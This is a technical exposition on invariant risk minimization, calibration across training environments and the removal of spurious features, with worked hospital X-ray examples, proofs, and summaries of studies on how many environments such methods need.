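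So a classifier calibrated in both hospitals either uses X1 alone or is constant, and it does not use the mark in either case. This argument requires only two environments and no assumption about the form of the classifier. The theorem of Wald and colleagues for many continuous features requires linear classifiers and more environments.

The result also extends beyond mixtures. With Y written as 0 or 1, calibration at score p means the average of Y − p is zero, counting only patients with that score. This average is linear in the distribution of patients, so it stays zero under any weighted combination of the two hospitals, even with a negative weight, provided the result is still a probability distribution. Here the distribution depends linearly on b. For a hospital with b = 0.9, where marks go mostly to healthy patients, the distribution is about 2.48 times hospital A's minus 1.48 times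 hospital B's. Calibration in A and B therefore guarantees calibration for every value of b.

Calibration in the training environments guarantees nothing if a changes. Kamath and colleagues construct a continuous path of environments along which b first rises from 0 to 0.3 while a stays at 0.1. Then b stays fixed and a rises towards 1. Training on the whole first stretch covers infinitely many environments, and a classifier that uses only X1 is calibrated in all of them. By the end of the second stretch, X1 is almost always wrong. They also prove that if there are finitely many possible inputs and the path is analytic, which roughly means that any short piece of it determines the rest, then almost any two environments on the path are enough to identify everything that is invariant along all of it. The assumption that the path is analytic seems hard to check for hospitals.

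The share of ill patients also has to be the same across environments. If only 20% of the patients in B were ill, a patient with cloudy lungs would have a 59% chance of being ill in B and an 85% chance in A. A classifier that groups patients by X1 would then not be calibrated in both environments, and neither would one that gives every patient the same probability.

### How IRMv1 can prefer the mark

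Kamath and colleagues set a = 0.1 and trained on environments with b = 0.2 and b = 0.25, so the stable feature is the more reliable one in both. The solutions below use the X-ray example, with predictions converted to probabilities of illness. The losses are half the mean squared error on labels of +1 and −1.

| Solution | Score if cloudy, marked | Score if cloudy, unmarked | Loss at b = 0.2 | Loss at b = 0.25 | Loss at b = 0.9 |
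|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM (X1 alone) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 as λ grows | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 relies on the mark more than ERM does and performs worse when the mark's meaning is reversed. Raising λ makes both problems worse, moving the solution steadily from the first row of the table to the third.

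The classifier is not calibrated at b = 0.2 or at b = 0.25. It gives cloudy, marked patients a score of 0.978, but 97.3% of them are ill at b = 0.2 and 96.4% at b = 0.25. It gives cloudy, unmarked patients a score of 0.647, but 69.2% of them are ill at b = 0.2 and 75% at b = 0.25. The scores are too high for the marked group and too low for the unmarked group, and these errors cancel exactly in IRMv1's condition in each environment. A penalty such as CLOvE, which is zero only for classifiers calibrated in every environment, rules this solution out.

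The algebra is short. Consider predictions that change sign when both features do. On two bits, these all have the form uX1 + vX2. Write c = 1 − 2a and dᵢ = 1 − 2bᵢ. IRMv1's penalty is then zero in environment i if

u² + v² + 2uvc·dᵢ = uc + v·dᵢ.

Subtracting the equation for one environment from the other gives 2uvc = v, so either v = 0 or u = 1/(2c). If v = 0, the solution is either the constant (u = 0) or X1 alone (u = c). If u = 1/(2c), then v = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4c²)). These last two solutions use the mark, and they exist only if a is below about 0.146 or above about 0.854. Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, supplied this derivation. The hospitals above narrowly avoid the problem because they have a = 0.15.

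More training environments do not necessarily help. Kamath and colleagues show that IRMv1's limiting solution stays the same no matter how many environments with b below 0.28 are added. All the solutions above have zero penalty for every b, so IRMv1 selects the one with the lowest training loss. That solution uses the mark as long as the mark is reliable in training.

Accuracy would not reveal the failure either. All three non-constant solutions score cloudy patients above 0.5 and clear ones below it, so they make the same yes-or-no diagnoses and differ only in their probabilities.

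Even exact IRM can choose a poor classifier, for a reason that applies equally to calibration. Kamath and colleagues describe a family of environments with two features that each take the values −1, 0 and 1. A classifier that uses either feature alone can be calibrated in every environment, with scores of 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65, but one that uses both cannot. The first feature always has the same distribution. The second is rarely 0 in some environments and almost always 0 in others. If it is rarely 0 in all the training environments, IRM picks it because it gives sharper scores there. In environments where it is almost always 0, the resulting classifier is still calibrated but hardly better than a constant, because it gives nearly everyone a score of 0.5.

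Exact invariance is also fragile. Kamath and colleagues took three environments with a = 0.25 and shifted the probabilities slightly, as sampling error might, so that a became 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251. When the penalty had to be exactly zero, only the constant predictor met the requirement. The IRMv1 solution with a light penalty hardly changed.

### IRM in recent tests

Lopez-Paz, another of IRM's inventors, wrote in December 2026 that evidence that IRM is better than ERM had been limited. He blames the difficulty of the optimization and the small amount of information in a label, only a few bits, which leaves many possible rules open. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for making models robust to changes in where data come from, similarly states that IRM's advantage outside the laboratory depends on the sample size and on how common and how strong the spurious correlation is.

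Some researchers have replaced IRMv1's derivative penalty. *RMBRec* (2026) penalized differences in average loss between environments instead, and got more stable results in experiments on recommendation systems. But equal loss is not the same as calibration. In Kamath and colleagues' last example, the classifier that uses the second feature is calibrated in every environment, but its loss varies between them.

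The most favourable recent evidence comes from *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, a November 2026 study of text classifiers. It used three collections of about 88,000 to 128,000 texts: book reviews that readers found helpful or not, news articles on four topics, and descriptions of thriller or romance films. A pretrained language model, DistilBERT, converted each text into 768 numbers. The study then trained a single linear layer on these numbers with both ERM and IRMv1, so only the training objective differed.

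The researchers built shortcuts into the texts in three ways. First, they inserted a neutral word, such as "pine" or "ash", that matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. Second, they inserted a word that was correlated with a hidden variable that also influenced the label. Third, they selectively removed texts so that, for example, most of the remaining romances had long descriptions and most of the thrillers had short ones. In the test data, each shortcut was correlated with the opposite label.

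IRMv1 had higher test accuracy than ERM in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. The gain was largest for film descriptions with inserted words, where ERM scored 14.7% and IRMv1 72.8%. On data like the training data, IRMv1 was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ERM because it gave up a feature that works there.

These effects are large, but the conditions suited IRM. The classes had the same proportions in every environment, which avoids the base-rate problem described above. For the inserted words, the researchers also flipped 20% of the training labels, so predictions based on a text's real content would be wrong at least that often. Kamath and colleagues found that with cross-entropy, the loss used here, IRMv1's extra solutions appear when a is below 0.077. The main test was therefore outside that range, and because it measured accuracy, it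 would probably not have revealed those solutions anyway.

The researchers also chose λ using accuracy on the reversed test data, which nobody has when deploying a model in a new place. The search results are less uniform than the headline figures. For news articles with inserted words and no flipped labels, ERM reached 80.7% and IRMv1 reached 73.3% at the chosen λ. For the shortcut based on a hidden variable, ERM beat IRMv1 on every dataset and at every λ in the search, which is hard to reconcile with the main results.

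Two further experiments used less artificial shortcuts. In one, classifiers predicted a person's profession from a biography, for ten pairs of professions such as physician and nurse. The person's gender was the typical one for the profession in 99% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test data. Average accuracy was 43.4% with ERM and 78.8% with IRMv1. For attorneys and paralegals, it rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

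The other experiment inserted actors' names into 5% of film reviews, Morgan Freeman mostly into positive ones and Adam Sandler mostly into negative ones. When the names were later paired with the opposite sentiment, ERM's accuracy was 57.4%, against 75.9% on the original reviews. With λ = 100, IRMv1 scored 67.1% and 71.6%, so the names did less harm but the model was less accurate on the original reviews. The results by class show that it still used the names. Putting Freeman into negative reviews lowered accuracy by 14.8 points, while putting Sandler into positive ones raised it by 5.1 points, so for that class the penalty had overcorrected and reversed the effect.

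## The theorem for linear models

The two-bit example had only four kinds of patient, so one could check every possible grouping. That no longer works when features vary continuously and a classifier can combine hundreds of them. Wald and colleagues prove that a classifier calibrated across environments still ignores spurious features if the features are Gaussian, the score is linear and there are enough sufficiently different environments. They regard the theorem as a motivation for using calibration with real models, not a full justification.

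### What the theorem assumes

Write the label as Y = +1 for ill and −1 for healthy. The features come in two blocks, a stable block u and a spurious block z, and z contains d features. In environment i,

u given Y is Gaussian with mean Y·μ_u and covariance Σ_u,
z given Y is Gaussian with mean Y·μᵢ and covariance Σᵢ.

Only μᵢ and Σᵢ carry the index i, so only the spurious block differs between environments. All the features are effects of the label, as the signs of disease and the marks are in an X-ray. Theorem 1 also assumes the following:

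1. Once the label is known, u and z are independent.
2. The proportion of ill patients, η, is the same in every environment.
3. The classifier is linear. It computes s = a·u + w·z + b and turns s into a probability with an invertible function, such as the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).
4. There are unlimited data, so calibration is exact.
5. There are k training environments, with k greater than 2d.
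6. The environments are in general position: for every non-zero vector x of length d, the k vectors (Σᵢx + μᵢ, 1) span all d + 1 dimensions.

If a linear classifier is calibrated in all k training environments, then w = 0, so it ignores every spurious feature in z. It is also calibrated in every other environment of this kind, because its score depends only on u, whose relation to the label never changes.

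### The proof

The intercept b only shifts the score, so leave it out for the moment. Given the label, s is a weighted sum of Gaussian features and is therefore Gaussian itself. Its mean is Y·mᵢ and its variance is vᵢ, where

mᵢ = a·μ_u + w·μᵢ,
vᵢ = aᵀΣ_u a + wᵀΣᵢ w.

The variance splits into two terms because the two blocks are independent given the label.

The next step is to find the probability of illness for a patient with a given s. The scores of ill patients follow a bell curve centred at mᵢ, and those of healthy patients follow one of the same width centred at −mᵢ. The logarithm of the ratio of the two curves at s is [(s + mᵢ)² − (s − mᵢ)²]/(2vᵢ), which simplifies to 2mᵢs/vᵢ. The log-odds of illness are therefore

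log(η/(1 − η)) + 2(mᵢ/vᵢ)·s.

This is a straight line in s whose slope is twice the score's mean divided by its variance. A calibrated classifier must assign the same probability of illness to a given s in every environment, so mᵢ/vᵢ must equal the same number t in all of them.

If t were zero, s would contain no information about the label, and every patient would have probability η. But a classifier with any non-zero weight gives different patients different probabilities, so it could not be calibrated. Therefore t = 0 only if all the weights are zero.

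If t is not zero, multiply all the weights by t. This multiplies mᵢ by t and vᵢ by t², so the ratio becomes 1 and mᵢ = vᵢ. Moving the spurious terms to one side gives

wᵀΣᵢw − μᵢ·w = a·μ_u − aᵀΣ_u a.

The right-hand side does not depend on the environment, so we call it c. Each environment gives one quadratic equation, and the same w and c must solve all of them.

Quadratic equations are awkward, but these can be treated as linear. Each one can be written as

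(Σᵢw − μᵢ)·w − c = 0,

which makes the vector (w, −c) perpendicular to the vector (Σᵢw − μᵢ, 1). Suppose w is not zero. Then general position, applied to x = −w, implies that the k vectors (Σᵢw − μᵢ, 1) span all d + 1 dimensions. (The signs of the first d entries are reversed, which does not affect the span.) Only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, and (w, −c) is not zero. This is a contradiction, so w = 0.

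The proof does not show that the stable weights a are useful. If all the weights are zero, the classifier assigns every example the probability η, which is calibrated because η is the same in every environment. A classifier that uses only one of several stable features can also be calibrated.

### Measure zero and the number of environments

Wald and colleagues show that general position almost always holds if k is greater than 2d, even though it has to hold for every x. The lists of environments that violate it have measure zero, which means that they take up no volume among all possible lists, just as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper. If someone drew the covariance matrices at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of a violation would be zero, whatever the means were.

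But real hospitals are not random draws. Two hospitals that train their technicians together may mark images in exactly the same way, and then the second adds nothing to the first. Hospitals that are almost alike can technically satisfy the condition and still be impossible to tell apart with finite data.

The number 2d comes from counting dimensions. For a given x, the k vectors, each with a 1 appended, form the rows of a matrix with d + 1 columns. The rows typically fail to span all d + 1 dimensions when some linear combination of the first d columns equals the column of ones. Its d coefficients must satisfy k equations, which leaves k − d conditions that the environments would have to meet by coincidence. Because x can be any non-zero vector, its d entries provide d more free variables for meeting those conditions. When k > 2d, the k − d conditions still outnumber these d variables.

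The theorem requires more environments than its conclusion needs, as counting the quadratic equations shows. For a given non-zero w, wᵀΣᵢw − μᵢ·w must be the same in all k environments, which gives k − 1 conditions, and w has d entries to adjust. So if k is at least d + 2, the sets of k environments that allow a non-zero w have measure zero. With 100 spurious features, 102 environments are enough, instead of 201.

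Wald and colleagues reach the same number, d + 2, in the special case where the spurious features are independent given the label and share a variance σᵢ² within each environment. Their condition is then easy to check because it only requires the matrix with rows (μᵢ, σᵢ², 1) to have full rank.

### A worked example

Suppose that ill and healthy patients are equally common and that there is one stable and one spurious feature. The stable feature has mean +1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, with variance 1 in each group. In environment 1, the spurious feature has mean +2 for ill patients and −2 for healthy ones, with variance 3. In environment 2, its means are +1 and −1, and its variance is 1.

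With a logistic function and no intercept, a classifier with weights (a, w) is calibrated if the slope 2mᵢ/vᵢ is 1, or

a² + 3w² = 2a + 4w in environment 1,
a² + w² = 2a + 2w in environment 2.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2w² = 2w, so w is either 0 or 1. If w = 0, then a is 0 or 2. If w = 1, then a² − 2a − 1 = 0, so a is 1 + √2 or 1 − √2. These four classifiers are calibrated in both environments, and two of them use the spurious feature.

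In a third environment, the spurious feature has mean −1 and variance 1, which reverses its relation to illness. The table gives each classifier's accuracy when it predicts illness for scores above 0.5.

| Weights (stable, spurious) | Environment 1: mean 2, variance 3 | Environment 2: mean 1, variance 1 | Environment 3: mean −1, variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| (1 + √2, 1) | 93% | 90% | 71% |
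| (1 − √2, 1) | 81% | 71% | 10% |
| (0, 0) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The classifier with weights (1 + √2, 1) is the most accurate of the four in both of the first two environments. Its mean is 3 + √2 and its variance is 6 + 2√2 in environment 1, and they are 2 + √2 and 4 + 2√2 in environment 2, so the ratio of mean to variance is 1/2 in both. The spurious feature is a stronger signal in environment 1, but it is also noisier. It adds 1 more to the mean and 2 more to the variance than it does in environment 2, which leaves the ratio of 1/2 unchanged.

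In environment 3 the mean is only √2, while the variance is 4 + 2√2, so the slope falls from 1 to √2 − 1, or about 0.41. A score of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.20, but the true log-odds are 0.41 times that, or 0.91, which is a probability of about 0.71. In a more extreme environment, where the spurious feature's mean was −10, the classifier would misclassify nearly every case.

Requiring calibration in environment 3 as well adds the equation a² + w² = 2a − 2w. Together with the equation for environment 2, this gives 4w = 0, so w must be zero. This agrees with Theorem 1, which requires more than two environments when d = 1.

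That last step did not use environment 1, so environments 2 and 3 are enough on their own to rule out the spurious feature. They have the same variance and different means, so no change in noise can offset the change in signal. Environments 1 and 3 are also enough. Their equations allow w = 3, but the stable weight would then have to satisfy a² − 2a + 15 = 0, which has no real solution. Only the pair of environments 1 and 2 lets a calibrated classifier use the spurious feature, so how environments differ can matter as much as how many there are.

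### Regression with causes that shift

In Theorem 1, no cause of the label is among the features. Theorem 2 covers a setting in which some features are causes whose distribution differs between environments, as smoking does between hospitals. Wald and colleagues switch from classification to regression because it allows an exact analysis. The label Y is now a number, such as the size of a tumour, and in environment i

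x has mean νᵢ and covariance Cᵢ,
Y = β·x + ξ, where the noise ξ has variance σ²,
z = Y·μᵢ + ηᵢ, where the noise ηᵢ has covariance Σᵢ.

All variables are Gaussian. x contains the d_c causal features, and z contains the d spurious ones. The causal weights β are the same in every environment.

The model predicts Y as f = a·x + w·z and also gives a single number for the variance of Y around its prediction. It is calibrated if, among all cases with prediction p, the average of Y is p and the variance of Y equals that number. By Theorem 2, a calibrated model has a = β and w = 0, so it recovers the causal weights exactly.

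This time the weights on the causes are fixed. Suppose first that the model ignores z. Its average prediction in environment i is a·νᵢ, while the average of Y is β·νᵢ. If the averages νᵢ vary in enough directions, the two can be equal in every environment only if a = β. A constant prediction also fails, because the average of Y must differ between at least two environments. The shifts in the causes therefore exclude the trivial solutions that Theorem 1 allows.

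If the model does use z, equal averages require

(β − a)·νᵢ = (w·μᵢ)(β·νᵢ)

in every environment. This is linear in the unknowns β − a and w. Given more than d_c + d + 1 environments whose means are not specially related, the only solution is zero, which proves the result from averages alone.

The second route needs fewer environments because it also uses second moments. The variance of Y around a calibrated prediction is

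σ² + βᵀCᵢ(β − a) − (w·μᵢ)(βᵀCᵢβ + σ²),

and it must be the same everywhere, since the model states only one number for it. Wald and colleagues combine this with the equation for the averages to eliminate w, which leaves equations in the causal weights and two constants. They then need only more than max(d_c + 2, d) environments. With ten causal and ten spurious features, the second route needs 13 environments and the first 22.

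The published condition for the second route requires a certain matrix to have full rank, but one sign in that matrix is wrong, and with the correct sign the matrix never has full rank. The elimination always leaves one family of solutions, a = (1 − q)β with w·μᵢ = q in every environment. These models move a share q of the weight from the causes to a combination of the spurious features that responds to Y equally strongly in every environment. Requiring the vectors (μᵢ, 1) to span d + 1 dimensions excludes these models, because then no combination of the spurious features has the same non-zero response in all environments. With this corrected condition, the theorem's conclusion and the number of environments remain the same.

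Wald and colleagues add that the theorem covers stable effects of the label, such as signs of disease. In a Gaussian model, one can treat these effects like additional causes, because the distribution of Y given both the causes and these effects is the same in every environment.

### How many environments IRM needs

Exact IRM chooses the classifier with the lowest loss among those calibrated in every training environment, so the same counting should apply to it. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020), which predates the calibration theorem, studies exact IRM with linear representations and unlimited data. It covers the special case where the spurious features are independent given the label and have the same variance.

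Their negative result is that IRM fails if there are d environments or fewer and the spurious means μᵢ are linearly independent. The proof constructs a combination p·z of the spurious features for which

p·μᵢ = σᵢ²·r

with the same number r in every environment. There are at most d such equations and d entries in p, so a solution always exists. The mean of p·z divided by its variance is then the same everywhere, and p·z looks like a stable feature.

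Suppose there are two kinds of mark, each with variance 1. Among ill patients in hospital A, the first kind averages 2 and the second averages 1, and these averages are swapped in hospital B. Neither mark is stable, but their sum averages 3 in both hospitals. If we add the stable feature from the worked example, the weights (2, 3, 3) give a classifier that is calibrated in both hospitals and 99% accurate. In a hospital where the two marks average −2 and −1 among ill patients, its accuracy is about 7%. IRM ranks this classifier above the stable feature alone, which is 84% accurate everywhere. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that even a classifier that uses only spurious features can satisfy IRM's constraint and beat the best stable one on the training environments, if the combined signal is strong enough.

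This does not depend on the features sharing one variance. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, prove that for almost all covariance matrices there is a non-zero w with

wᵀΣᵢw = μᵢ·w

in every environment, again if there are at most d environments with linearly independent means. This is the quadratic equation from the proof of Theorem 1 with c = 0, which is its value for a classifier that uses no stable features. So the result limits calibration as much as IRM. With two spurious features, each equation describes an ellipse through the origin. Two ellipses that cross at the origin must cross again somewhere, since closed curves in a plane cross an even number of times, and the other crossing is the unwanted classifier.

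In their positive result, Rosenfeld and colleagues state that IRM finds the best stable classifier when there are more than d environments. Wald and colleagues accept this and conclude that calibration needs one more environment than IRM, because IRM's loss minimization removes one more degree of freedom.

The worked example contradicts that count. It has one spurious feature and two environments, but the classifier with weights (1 + √2, 1) satisfies IRM's constraint. That classifier also has a lower loss in both environments than one using only the stable feature, so minimizing the loss selects the wrong classifier.

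The explanation lies in a condition in the appendix. Rosenfeld and colleagues write the mean of one environment as a combination of the others, μ = Σ αᵢμᵢ, and require that the ratio

(σ² − Σ αᵢσᵢ²)/(1 − Σ αᵢ)

not be the same for every environment. In the worked example, it is (3 − 2·1)/(1 − 2) = −1 for environment 1 and (1 − 0.5·3)/(1 − 0.5) = −1 for environment 2. The same happens with any d + 1 environments in general position. Their means satisfy only one linear relation, and solving it for a different mean does not change the ratio. The condition can therefore hold only from d + 2 environments on, which is where the guarantee for calibration starts too.

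With exactly d + 1 environments, whether an unwanted solution exists depends on the specific numbers, as the three pairs in the worked example show. This may be why Rosenfeld and colleagues' experiment seems to support their count. Its three stable features allowed 71.9% accuracy, and its six spurious features allowed 99.8% until their relation to the label was reversed. With up to six environments, IRM usually did as badly as ERM after the reversal. With more than six, it did about as well as the best stable classifier. At seven environments, an unwanted solution may not exist, and if it does, it is an isolated point that an optimizer can miss. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest the same explanation for a few runs that found the stable classifier with only six environments. Training was also unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they tuned it carefully.

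All of these guarantees depend on linearity. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a non-linear classifier that uses only the stable features for cases that resemble the training data and all the features for other cases. In one version, with 100 spurious features of variance 1, it differs from the best stable classifier on at most about four training cases in a million, so it would pass any realistic check in the training environments. In a new environment whose mean is far enough from the training means, it behaves like ERM on nearly every case. If the spurious correlations are also strongly reversed there, it is almost always wrong.

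### Methods that need fewer environments

The requirement of roughly one environment per spurious feature is hard to meet, because an image can contain thousands of spurious features and few studies have data from more than a handful of hospitals. Some later algorithms need far fewer environments because they compare the features themselves across environments, whereas calibration uses only scores and labels.

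Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, propose two such algorithms for the setting of Rosenfeld and colleagues. The first, ISR-Mean, works as follows:

1. In each environment, average the features of all the cases with a positive label.
2. Find the directions in which these averages differ between environments.
3. Discard those directions and train an ordinary linear classifier on what remains.

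In the worked example, ill patients average (1, 2) in environment 1 and (1, 1) in environment 2. The averages differ only in the second feature, so ISR-Mean discards that feature, although the same two environments were not enough for calibration. In general, ISR-Mean needs d + 1 environments. It would fail on hospitals A and B with the two kinds of mark, because the sum of the marks has the same average in both hospitals.

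The second algorithm, ISR-Cov, compares the covariance matrices of two environments. If the spurious features have variance σ₁² in one environment and σ₂² in the other, the difference between the matrices is zero in every stable direction and non-zero in every spurious one. Two environments are then enough for any number of spurious features. This relies on the strong assumption that all spurious features have the same variance within an environment and that this variance changes between environments.

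On synthetic data with five stable and five spurious features, both algorithms performed as the theory predicts. ISR-Mean matched the ideal classifier with more than five environments, and ISR-Cov matched it with two if the variances differed.

Wang and colleagues also applied ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov to the internal features of trained neural networks, where the theory no longer holds. On photos of waterbirds and landbirds, with water and land backgrounds as the two environments, an ERM network had an accuracy of 62.9% on its worst combination of bird and background. ISR-Mean raised this to 76.1% and ISR-Cov to 82.5%. For a network already trained to do well on its worst group, the accuracy barely changed, from 90.8% to 90.4% with ISR-Mean and 91.0% with ISR-Cov.

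*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang and Balasubramaniam, 2023) extends the approach to problems with several classes. Each class has its own averages to compare, so about d/K + 1 environments suffice for K classes. The version for regression needs d + 1 environments.

Chen and colleagues allow the spurious features to have any covariance matrix that includes some random variation independent between environments. Their algorithm, iterative feature matching (IFM), divides the environments into small groups. In the first group, it finds the largest set of directions in which the features' covariance, given the label, is the same in every environment, and discards the other directions. It then repeats this with each new group, using only the directions that remain. A spurious direction may match by coincidence in one group but is unlikely to match in a new one, so each round removes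 at least about half of the remaining spurious directions. The number of rounds, and hence of environments, grows only with the logarithm of d.

In a simulation with 32 spurious features and between 3 and 15 environments, IFM had higher test accuracy than the other methods Chen and colleagues compared, including IRM and ERM. Under their assumptions, a simple algorithm needs only a constant number of environments, but they call it "extremely brittle". On images of digits with added noise, IFM's matching stage would not have extracted anything informative about the label, so they tested the idea of matching at several layers of a network instead of IFM itself.

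| Method | Assumption about the spurious features | Environments that suffice | With d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, Theorem 1 | General position | 2d + 1 | 201 |
| Calibration, counting the quadratic equations | None, except for a set of measure zero | d + 2 | 102 |
| IRM | One shared variance, non-degenerate | d + 2 (published as d + 1) | 102 |
| ISR-Mean | Means differ in every direction | d + 1 | 101 |
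| ISR-Cov | One shared variance, which changes | 2 | 2 |
| IFM | Random variation in covariances | Proportional to log d, up to further logarithmic factors | Not specified |

Calibration is still useful despite the lower numbers, because ISR and IFM need the number of stable directions as an input and assume that a stable feature has the same distribution, given the label, in every environment. A feature that causes the label can violate this assumption. In the earlier example of smoking and lung cancer, 67% of the cancer patients smoke in hospital A and 92% in hospital B, because B has more smokers overall. ISR-Mean would therefore treat smoking as spurious. In the regression setting of Theorem 2, calibration keeps such a feature and gives it the correct weight.

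### Directions and search

The number of environments is a rough guide because environments can differ a lot in some directions and not at all in others. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a more precise measure for linear Gaussian data, the separation γ. In the simplest case, γ is the largest difference between any two environments in the mean of any one spurious feature. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not reveal which features are stable.

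A large γ isn't enough either. The two kinds of mark each differ by 1 between hospitals A and B, so γ = 1, but their sum does not differ at all. Zhou and colleagues therefore also use the matrix

F = Σ over pairs of environments (μᵢ − μⱼ)(μᵢ − μⱼ)ᵀ,

whose smallest eigenvalue is zero if the means agree in some direction. For the marks it is zero, and the direction is exactly the sum that deceives IRM. Since k environments provide at most k − 1 independent differences, the smallest eigenvalue can be positive only if there are at least d + 1 of them. Environments that agree in their means can still differ in their variances, which F ignores but calibration does not. In the worked example, two environments with equal non-zero means and different variances would also have forced w to zero.

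Even if the environments determine the right answer, finding it may take too long. Theorem 1 applies to an existing classifier and gives no procedure for finding one. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) study a basic version of this search in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*. They ask whether there is a set of features for which the best linear prediction has the same non-zero weights in two environments, given the exact covariances of the features and the label in each. For Gaussian data with mean zero, that prediction would be calibrated in both environments.

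They prove that this question is NP-hard, so no algorithm can answer it in a reasonable time for every large problem unless P = NP. Trying every set is impractical beyond a few dozen features, since 50 features have about 10¹⁵ subsets. The problem stays hard even when the environments leave only one correct answer or when approximately good predictions are enough. Zhou and colleagues find a similar gap between what the data determine and what a fast algorithm can recover, also with as few as two environments. Their result depends on an unproved assumption about how hard a related problem is.

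These are worst cases. ISR avoids the search because its assumptions turn the problem into a standard matrix calculation. For data that don't meet those assumptions, Gu and colleagues propose a compromise that penalizes each feature according to how much predictions that include it can vary between environments. A strong penalty leads to the causal weights under additional conditions, while a weak one keeps some spurious features. They argue that the weak penalty can work better if the new environment resembles the old ones, since a spurious feature such as the grass behind a cow is still informative there.

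## When calibration misleads about reliance

By Theorem 1, a linear classifier that is calibrated in enough sufficiently different hospitals ignores the spurious features. If one of the theorem's assumptions fails, a model can be calibrated in every hospital and still use spurious features (false assurance), or be miscalibrated while using only stable ones (a false alarm). False assurance can come from having too few hospitals for a linear model, but it also has causes that adding hospitals alone would not fix. The numbers in the examples below are invented unless they come from a named study.

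### A link that never varies

Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which shows up on later X-rays. Zech and colleagues note that many NIH images labeled "collapsed lung" contain such a tube, so a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse.

Suppose that 10% of patients on the wards of hospitals A and B have a collapsed lung, and that 80% of these patients and 2% of the others have a chest tube. A model that uses only the tube can be calibrated in both hospitals by assigning a probability of 0.82 to patients who have one and 0.02 to the rest. In an emergency department where 10% of patients have a collapsed lung but nobody has been treated yet, the model assigns 0.02 to everyone and misses every case.

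This case violates general position, and in Zhou and colleagues' terms, the separation γ is zero. The remedy is to choose the environments differently, since adding one emergency department helps but adding more wards with the same practice does not.

Zhou and colleagues propose a rough check on whether environments differ enough. The check takes the difference between each feature's largest and smallest correlation with the label across environments, then uses the median of these differences over all features to measure diversity. But the median can easily be high even when one feature among thousands, such as a tube, has the same correlation with the label in every environment.

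### Images that reveal their hospital

Now suppose the spurious feature's correlation with illness reverses between hospitals. Half the patients in each hospital are ill. In A, 90% of marked patients and 10% of unmarked ones are ill, and in B the percentages are swapped. Each image also carries a watermark with the hospital's name.

A model can give a score of 0.9 to marked patients from A and unmarked patients from B, and 0.1 to everyone else. It is perfectly calibrated in both hospitals without using the lungs at all. Its accuracy is 90%, compared with 85% for a model that uses only cloudy lungs, as in the earlier examples. Its squared error is also lower, at 0.09 against 0.1275, so it ranks higher under both ERM and exact IRM. If a third hospital has A's watermark but marks patients as B does, only 10% of its patients with a score of 0.9 are ill.

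The linearity assumption fails here. A linear score adds the same amount for a mark in every hospital, but this model has to raise the score for a mark in A and lower it in B, which a neural network can easily do.

If the base rates differ, a model can be calibrated using the watermark alone. In the data of Zech and colleagues, the rate of pneumonia is 0.342 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at NIH. A model that gives every image the rate of its site is calibrated at both. This model can be linear, and the case violates the assumption of equal base rates.

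Both models are examples of a general result. Suppose X determines E, so that no input occurs in two environments, and let f*(x) = E[Y | X = x] on the pooled data. For an input x from environment e, the name of the environment adds no information, so E[Y | X = x, E = e] = f*(x). Averaging over all the inputs in e that have the score p gives

E[Y | f*(X) = p, E = e] = E[f*(X) | f*(X) = p, E = e] = p.

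So f* is calibrated in every training environment, whatever features it uses. It also has the lowest squared error of any classifier on the pooled data, and ERM approaches it with enough data and a flexible enough model. Ordinary training can therefore produce calibration across environments without an explicit calibration objective.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved a more general version. Their subject is fairness, so their groups are defined by attributes such as race or gender and not by hospital, but the mathematics is the same. They show that for any function Φ of the features, the classifier

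E[Y | Φ(X), E]

is calibrated in every group. If Φ is constant, this is the model that reads only the watermark. If Φ is the mark, it is the model that combines the two. Once a model knows the hospital, calibration does not rule out any choice of further features.

Liu and colleagues also cover models that only come close to the best predictor. Let L(f) be the average loss of f, and L* the loss of b(X, E) = E[Y | X, E], the best predictor that uses both the features and the group. With squared error, they show that the average calibration gap within groups is at most 4√(L(f) − L*).

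The 4 can be replaced with 1, because among cases with the same group and score, the gap between the score and the true frequency is the average of f − b. The average gap is therefore at most the average of |f − b|, which is at most √E[(f − b)²] = √(L(f) − L*).

They split the excess loss L(f) − L* into three parts:

1. how far f is from the best model in its family;
2. how far that model is from the best possible function of X;
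3. the average of Var(b(X, E) | X), which measures how much the best prediction still depends on the environment once X is known.

The third part is zero if X determines E. In the first example of the Background section, patients with cloudy lungs and a mark got a score of 0.9, but 85% of them were ill in A and 95% in B. For these patients the third part is 0.05² = 0.0025, the square of the gap between the score and the rate of illness in each hospital. If the images carried a watermark identifying the hospital, the model could give 0.85 in A and 0.95 in B. The gap would disappear, but the model would still be using the mark in B. A difference like 85% against 95% among patients with the same score therefore appears only if the model can't tell which hospital an image came from or doesn't use that information.

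### How far this applies to deep networks

Liu and colleagues tested their theory with logistic regression on tabular data, not with deep networks on images. In one dataset, the task was to predict whether each of 48,842 people earned more than $50,000 a year. Even without race and gender among the features, the observed frequencies for the different groups agreed within their confidence intervals at every score level. Liu and colleagues name three conditions for this agreement: a rich enough family of models, enough training data, and features that approximately predict the group.

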